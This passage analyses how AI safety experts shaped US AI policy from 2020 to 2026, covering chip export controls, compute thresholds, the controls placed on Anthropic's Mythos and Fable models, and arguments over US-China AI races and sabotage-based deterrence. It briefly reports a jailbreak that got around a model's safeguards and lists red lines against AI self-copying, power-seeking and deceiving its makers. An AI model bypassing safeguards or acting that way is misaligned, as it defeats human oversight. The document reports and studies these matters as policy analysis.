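Much of the reasoning had appeared in papers from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. In 2020 Ben Buchanan described AI as the product of algorithms, data and computing power, and argued that governments could control computing power most easily. His colleagues Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn identified chipmaking machines as the narrowest point in the supply chain. The best machines came from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan and Flynn advised these countries to withhold the machines from China, so that it would keep needing imported chips, and then to deny chips to particular users such as the Chinese armed forces. Khan later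 joined the National Security Council, where Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, ran the technology team.

The controls on machines closely matched this advice, but the controls on chips went well beyond it because they covered all of China. They also went beyond the goal of the National Security Commission on AI, which had wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Three weeks before the rule came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible".

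Officials had also begun restricting China's access to chip technology before most of these papers were written. In 2019 Trump's first administration restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML, a Dutch firm, from shipping its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The US government would probably have tightened its controls in the 2020s even without CSET. The experts contributed by making computing power for AI the target and working out which goods to restrict. They had much less to do with the government's wish to hold China back. The rule's stated reasons were mainly Chinese weapons, military decision-making and surveillance, not the danger of losing control of AI.

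Trump's second administration kept the controls on chipmaking machines but loosened those on chips. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again in July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Khan and Flynn had also wanted China to depend on American chips, but as a way to cut off dangerous users. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the Commerce Department's formula, more than three times the 2022 limit.

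Enforcement has also slowed. As of July 2026, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls had not added a name to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, and about five weeks at a third of full speed.

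A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate how much computing a training run will use before the run starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that better algorithms and data keep changing what a given amount of computing can produce, so a fixed threshold soon covers the wrong models.

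The 10^26-operation threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is good evidence of expert influence. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, had suggested that number as one possible cut-off. RAND also helped draft the order, although its own account and Politico's differ on how much. That December, European Union lawmakers agreed on the terms of their AI Act, which uses the same kind of threshold but sets it at 10^25. Many of the same researchers were advising both the US and the EU, although the two might have reached the idea separately.

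Even without the experts, Biden would probably have signed some order on AI that year, though it might well have had no compute threshold. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and 15 companies had already promised the White House they would test their models and share information about risks. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had also worried the president.

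The order lasted less than 15 months. Trump repealed it on the day he took office, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. Three days later he signed another order that, according to a news report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended the safety testing requirements. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring companies to report regularly but never finished it. The threshold is still used elsewhere, including in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

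Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, lasted longer, as Trump left it in force for 16 months. It made CAISI AI companies' main government contact for voluntary safety testing and assigned classified tests to agencies with the relevant expertise, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) for cyber attacks and the Energy Department for nuclear weapons. An accompanying framework told agencies not to use AI to remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Buchanan and Chhabra both worked on the memorandum, so experts helped write it, alongside people who had listened to experts.

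### What survived in the Action Plan

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing" about safety. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but he kept the office and its tests for security risks.

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 did the same for several of the AI safety community's other proposals. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the plan's recommendations in detail.

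| Proposal | Under Biden | In the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report on large training runs | Required above 10^26 operations | Absent |
| Government tests of frontier AI | Voluntary, through CAISI and security agencies | Kept, with CAISI leading on weapons and cyber risks |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A condition of federal research money | Kept, with checks on customers |
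| Research on interpretability (how AI systems work) and on keeping them under human control | Supported as part of safety research | A priority for CAISI, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency |
| Export controls on chips and machines | Expanded several times | Stronger enforcement, and new controls on parts for the machines |
| Work on misinformation and bias | In federal guidance on AI risk | Misinformation and diversity to come out of the guidance |

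Proposals survived if officials could present them as protection against an enemy or a weapon, and if they required little of American companies. DNA screening meets both conditions, since it mainly burdens laboratories and their suppliers. So does research on controlling AI, which the committee's briefing mentions in the same sentence as attacks by "adversaries such as China". Compulsory reporting does not meet the second condition. Proposals on misinformation and bias were associated with the Democrats and were unlikely to survive however they were worded.

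Some experts adapted their arguments to this. Anthropic's advice to the White House in March 2025 dealt mostly with national security testing, chip controls and protecting laboratories from spies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed an earlier California bill on AI safety, helped write the plan during a few months at the White House. He still kept many of these proposals, which suggests that they had become respectable outside the community that invented them.

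But the White House didn't have to give up much to include these recommendations. It received more than 10,000 public comments, so almost any recommendation would resemble something an expert had sent in. A House committee had already passed bills on testing and DNA screening in 2024, and a bipartisan task force had recommended better AI evaluations that December. Officials also wanted to know what Chinese models could do, and CAISI could tell them. Experts supplied much of the plan's technical content, but it's hard to find a place where they changed officials' minds.

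The plan was also only a list of recommendations. It called for stricter enforcement of chip controls in the same month that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic showed its Mythos model to a small group of companies and said it was too good at finding software flaws for general release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Within weeks the White House was preparing to test frontier models before release, although Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) judged that the administration had spent its first year dismantling all of Biden's meaningful safety efforts.

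This is the clearest case of officials acting against their earlier position. Tests probably influenced them more than arguments, because the administration had heard the arguments for years. There are two reasons for caution. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the policy was in preparation before Mythos came out. Anthropic also had something to gain, since the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after their contract talks failed. *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (Axios, 2026) quotes a critic who thought the company was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government". That may be so, but UK AISI's tests had independently confirmed that the model was unusually capable.

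Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called him to object, and Fortune (2026) reported similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced AI. The signing was cancelled within hours. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". But the industry was divided. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, and that the order's opponents won because they had allies in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office.

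Trump signed a revised order on 2 June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of how well they can carry out cyber attacks. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had asked for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

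The order replaced Biden's compute threshold with one based on what a model can do. Evaluators and several AI companies had favoured this approach since 2023 because it measures the danger more directly. The new order covered only cyber attacks, while Biden's had also covered biology and loss of human control. Anthropic says it worked with the government on the approach for ten weeks, so its staff probably had some influence on the design. The people who phoned Trump influenced what the government could demand, and the 30-day limit looks like a compromise between them and Bessent's side.

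### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. *Speed Over Caution*, an article in Small Wars Journal, describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

The memorandum nevertheless uses much of the language of AI safety. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. It also directs agencies to fund research on these properties and to agree on standard ways to test for them within 120 days.

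Much of it, though, is about who controls the AI. The same paragraph requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. Another requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Anthropic had just refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Safety researchers mostly worry that operators will lose control of an AI, but officials were at least as worried about depending on a supplier who might not comply with the government's wishes.

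The memorandum also rescinded the guidance that accompanied NSM-25, including the framework's rule on nuclear weapons. The published text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex, so the rule may remain there or in other policies.

### The controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting the model that got around the safeguards (a jailbreak). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. He did, and added that he was worried about every company's frontier models.

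The next day the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Shortly after 5 p.m., Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models.

Experts who examined the jailbreak thought it much less serious than officials did. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. The Amazon researchers had obtained one demonstration of an attack from Fable, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others could check it because the older models were on sale.

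The officials may have had other reasons. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links with China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Months of hostility between Anthropic and the administration probably contributed too. Most of these accounts rely on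 unnamed sources with a stake in the dispute.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, gave Congress a different explanation in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he replied that this was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision.

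Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contradicts the impression this gives. It reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that the results had little influence, and that the decision came from a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Transformer's main funder also funds much of the AI safety community, which would like a stronger CAISI. But Transformer's account gets some support from Anthropic, which said that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, its evaluation is unlikely to have caused the ban. CAISI can't easily settle the matter, because officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments.

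Technical work did more to end the controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI that checks for dangerous requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress". He lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic had agreed to several conditions, including looking for security problems proactively, as DW reported from a letter seen by Reuters.

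Transformer credits Bessent and Wiles with pressing the Commerce Department to reach a settlement. The classifier gave both sides a way to end the dispute, but many experts thought the fault it fixed was too small to justify the controls. Ball, by then outside government, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government's willingness to cut foreigners off so abruptly from the best American models showed that its decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind their own AI export programme.

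### The delay of GPT-5.6

In June, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the government's first such request before a launch. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of government had tested and approved it.

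CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licensing.

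The order's wording is narrower. Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, so the government can still use its existing powers under export law. Lutnick used those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI could have refused to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

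CAISI was more involved in this decision than in the ban on Fable, but it is hard to show that its tests affected the outcome. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in June that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and the release came exactly two weeks after that message became public. The government might have held the model back if CAISI had found something alarming. Since CAISI apparently did not, the episode shows only that officials wanted a test before they stopped objecting.

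### How far the experts' influence went

Experts' influence varied by case, from putting an issue on the agenda to changing what agencies did afterwards. They sometimes reached a higher level of influence without reaching a lower one.

| Decision | Agenda | Concepts | The decision itself | What agencies did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Slightly: officials already worried about China | Strongly | Probably, on which goods to restrict | Partly: the machine controls lasted better than the chip limits |
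| Order and memorandum, 2023–24 | Partly, with help from ChatGPT | Strongly | Yes, on the compute threshold and testing | Partly: reporting ended, but CAISI survived |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Slightly | Strongly | Little sign of it | Partly: CAISI kept testing |
| Order and memorandum, June 2026 | Strongly, through tests of Mythos | Strongly | Partly, on how to define a dangerous model | Unclear, since much of the work is secret |
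| Controls on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Yes, through Amazon's researchers | Slightly | Not on imposing them, perhaps on lifting them | Unclear |
| Delay of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Yes, because of Mythos | Partly | Unclear | Slightly: CAISI tested the model |

Experts had the most influence when officials had to write a general rule and needed a definition or a number for it. Such work takes months, few people want to do it, and the result can outlast the government that adopted it, as the 10^26 threshold did in California. Experts had the least influence in June 2026, when a few officials had to decide within a day what to do about one company's product. CAISI had the right expertise for that decision, but Jassy was the one who reached Bessent.

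## Can warnings about powerful AI start an arms race?

An expert who tells a government that AI could decide the balance of power may want it to be careful, but the government may conclude that it should build that AI before its rivals do. *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger of building such AI, introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to bring complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the same idea, in milder words, through later arguments that the United States must build the technology before China does.

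Something similar had already happened among companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold back on a dangerous technology or race to build it. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first state, and the rival faces the same choice.

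| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1.5 |

Each state does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back while its rival races, so its choice depends on how likely the rival is to race. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 1.5*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is below 40 per cent.

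Suppose officials put the chance at 30 per cent. Holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.55, so they hold back. An expert then persuades them that the chance is 60 per cent. Holding back is now worth 1.6 and racing 2.1, so they race. Neither country has done anything new, and the officials still think mutual restraint would be best. When the rival notices, it raises its own estimate and races too, which makes the expert's estimate look correct.

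Warnings can also change what officials think a race is worth. If an expert convinces them that the winner could dominate the world, they might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. They would then prefer to race whatever the rival does, so reassurance about the rival's plans would no longer help.

A warning about accidents has the opposite effect. Suppose officials believe that each country would lose 1 point if either side raced, because someone might lose control of the AI. Holding back is then better as long as *p* is below about 57 per cent. But if an expert warns both that the technology is dangerous and that the rival is 60 per cent likely to race for it, the government still has slightly more reason to race than to hold back.

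Real governments make repeated choices among more than two options, and they can try to find out what the rival is doing. But the example shows why telling a president that AI is dangerous is very different from saying that China is about to build it.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The letter added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee but gave it very little money. American work sped up in 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was practical. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, had already argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, so the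 best defence against a German bomb was to have one too.

Germany was not close to building a bomb. In 1942 its army decided that nobody could finish one in time to affect the war, and it handed the research back to civilian scientists. An Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 that showed how little the German scientists had achieved. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the work at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb, left when he learned there wasn't one, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered and dropped two on Japan three weeks later.

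The warning was reasonable given what the scientists knew in 1939, and far better founded than claims of a missile gap. Germany had excellent physicists and was about to start a war. If its opponents had held back and Germany had built a bomb, they could have lost that war. But the project continued after the threat of a German bomb had gone. By then it had staff, factories and other uses, including influence over the Soviet Union.

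Szilard also tried to slow the race by persuading physicists not to publish their work on fission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer contained papers on fission, and this led him to write to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

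### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI before publishing the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AGI as soon as 2027 and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, shortly after.

Aschenbrenner made the military argument in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 soldiers and killed tens of thousands of Iraqis. He reasoned that superintelligent AI would do decades of weapons research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be just as decisive. He thought the leading country might even be able to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used.

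He admitted that he did "not know the intentions" of the Chinese Communist Party, and that Chinese models were then no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. He still wanted Americans to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", because China could build power stations faster and steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American companies.

He argued for racing partly on safety grounds. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to make sure it could control its AI, while a country two months ahead would lose its lead if it did the same. He thought a treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain everything by secretly breaking it. He wanted America to wait until it was clearly winning, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted safety rules.

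The argument's weak point is how China would behave in the meantime. If its leaders believed the essay, they would expect permanent defeat and have strong reasons to speed up, steal more or attack. Aschenbrenner partly anticipated this, writing in a footnote that everyone behind would have a big incentive to disable the leader's computers. By announcing that it intends to win, one side may therefore shrink the lead it needs to pause without being overtaken.

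*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that the essay helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Kannegieter (2024) instead questioned the essay's premise that AGI is imminent, arguing in *Lawfare* that it rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000, made the idea the first of 32 recommendations in its annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before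 others. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

The report runs to nearly 800 pages, but it mentions AGI only where it recommends racing to build it, so it offers no evidence that China was doing the same. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), one commissioner, Michael Kuiken, explained why he had proposed the idea anyway. He had told his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and that they shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. This is prudent if a mistaken race does little harm. But if the assumption doesn't depend on intelligence, new intelligence can't correct it, which was also the problem with the missile gap.

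When the interviewer asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He was answering a question about who should own the technology, but American ownership doesn't help if nobody can control it.

It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner caused the recommendation. His essay came first, and he had predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Ivanka Trump had recommended the essay to her followers that September. In a forum discussion of the commission's proposal, one distressed member of the effective altruism movement wrote that "we contributed to this". But the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison, and Kuiken credited nobody else with the idea. The commission also had its own links with industry through Jacob Helberg, who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI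 and who advised the chief executive of Palantir, the military software supplier.

The US government adopted the language of Aschenbrenner's essay more readily than its proposals. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and that November President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a plan to use AI for scientific research in the national laboratories, to the Manhattan Project. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review of his predictions, found that by May 2026 Washington had not merged the AI laboratories, given them trillions of dollars or used emergency powers to build AGI, and that it had loosened the chip controls he wanted to tighten. So the essay had not started a government race by then. Private companies were racing hard, but they had commercial reasons to do so.

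### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would be a disaster. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They point out that satellites would easily spot a huge computing centre in the American desert, and that a large share of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. In their view, China would attack the project rather than wait to see whether America dominated China or lost control of the AI.

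They built their own proposal on this vulnerability. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, and knowing this should stop it from trying. The rivals have a ladder of options:

- Spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings
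- Secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
- Open cyber attacks on data centres or their power plants
- Physical attacks on the same targets
- Threats against things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments tell each other what they would treat as a provocation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that is only running a chatbot. Besides deterrence, they propose keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and expanding domestic chip and drone production.

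Sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If it cut the value of racing alone from 3 to 1 in the earlier example, holding back would be better as long as the rival was less than about 67 per cent likely to race.

Critics, including three analysts at RAND and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubted that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state practising MAIM has to strike first, based on a guess about a rival's AI work. There is no agreed test for when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for world power, so a government might start a war over a commercial product if it acts early, or act too late if it waits for certainty.

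Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. Bombs destroy chips, but the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere, and its researchers still know how to build another. MAIM can also create its own security dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks on AI projects. A country that found preparations for such an attack in its laboratories could hardly tell whether they were meant to deter a reckless project or to cripple its whole AI industry.

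The paper already addresses some of these objections. A very large project would be hard to hide, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and spies and hackers could still get in. Secret sabotage also gives governments an option short of bombing. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later replied to the critics that deterrence was still the best option.

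That may be true if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but their argument is more convincing as a warning against a Manhattan Project than as a plan for stability. The warning requires only the modest assumption that China would do something drastic if it expected to lose everything, while a stable standoff requires both governments to judge each other's projects correctly for years.

### Is China racing?

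Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University raised this problem in 2018, before most officials had heard of AGI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they distinguished the danger of a real race, in which developers neglect safety, from the danger of talking about one. Talk of a race can make cooperation look naive even if no race is under way, and it can persuade governments to start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked AI researchers to describe AI development in other ways.

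Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* found little evidence that China's government was racing for superintelligence in order to dominate other countries. China's published plans support this finding. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan. That target is ambitious for industrial policy but tiny for a country that expects to build superintelligence. Another plan, from August 2025, was mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI.

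A secret programme would not appear in public plans, and some Chinese companies want to go much further than those plans. DeepSeek has said since its founding that it is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. The Chinese government could decide to back them at any time, and American talk of winning might be one of its reasons. So even an estimate that was correct in 2025 may now be out of date.

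The counterargument is that the rivalry doesn't depend on what experts say. China published its plan seven years before Aschenbrenner's essay, and the United States imposed its main chip controls 20 months before it. Both countries want the economic benefits, and their armed forces would want better software even if nobody had heard of superintelligence. On this view, if experts kept quiet, governments would race anyway and know less about what could go wrong.

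Countries can be rivals without warnings about powerful AI, but some of these warnings seem to make the rivalry more dangerous. Two countries can compete for years over chips, exports and drones without either fearing permanent defeat. The claim that AI will let one of them disarm the other brings that competition closer to a fight for survival, and the evidence for the claim is weak. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to keep a lead large enough to impose its values unchallenged. A warning that either country could lose control of its AI gives both a reason to be careful, as long as it doesn't come with a prediction about who is about to win.

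### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Almost everyone in this debate argues from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from that history for governing AI. He found that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses, but apply it to military AI, where two sides may well build weapons in response to each other.

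The usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons are that software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead the work, AI changes quickly, and governments don't agree on the danger the way they did after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still provide useful concepts, show which policies are likely to fail, and make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss.

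The failures bear most directly on Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal after America has effectively won. In 1946 the United States offered, through the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, according to one study in the review, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Aschenbrenner's deal would look much the same. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty did better two decades later, according to the same study, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

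The philosopher Toby Ord drew another lesson from the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies stole its secrets despite the security at Los Alamos, so he expects rivals to stay close behind any leading AI project. That would leave little time for the safety work that Aschenbrenner wanted done during a pause.

In a mathematical model that Hatz describes, better safety work can increase the total danger if it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous in the model, which supports Aschenbrenner's preference for a wide lead. But the model doesn't show how a government could gain that lead without provoking its rival.

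Comparisons like these can't prove much. Nuclear weapons were invented once, and nobody knows what would have happened if Roosevelt had ignored Einstein's letter.

### What Chinese and Western experts agreed

If fear of a rival makes states race, meetings between experts from both sides might reduce that fear, as the Pugwash conferences tried to do during the Cold War. The best-known such meetings on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Regular participants include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

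In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines". No AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber attacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents, and to fund research on how to verify each other's promises. A statement from Shanghai in July 2025 focused on keeping AI under human control.

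The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate series of dialogues since 2019, in which former officials and security specialists discuss military AI. Participants had discussed the risks of AI in nuclear command for years before Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have made that agreement easier to reach, but the United States had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022, so the agreement did not require Biden to give anything up.

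China's government has also begun to voice some of the scientists' concerns. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, and in September an official framework listed loss of human control among AI's risks. Xue Lan, who has taken part in the scientists' dialogues, chairs an expert committee that advises the government on AI, so he has access to officials. But China's leaders also have many reasons of their own to want control over AI.

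The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI once, in Geneva in May 2024, and arranged no second meeting. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House announced that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still used "AI" in its notice of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026).

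The incident channel resembles the scientists' proposal in Venice two years earlier, but it resembles the Cold War hotline at least as much, and officials didn't need scientists to think of that. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a plan to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Experts probably had more influence on this plan, since evaluators developed those tests and persuaded governments to use them. According to the same article, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

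Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan in advance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders he opposed global rules for AI, while Xi asked for more coordination on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

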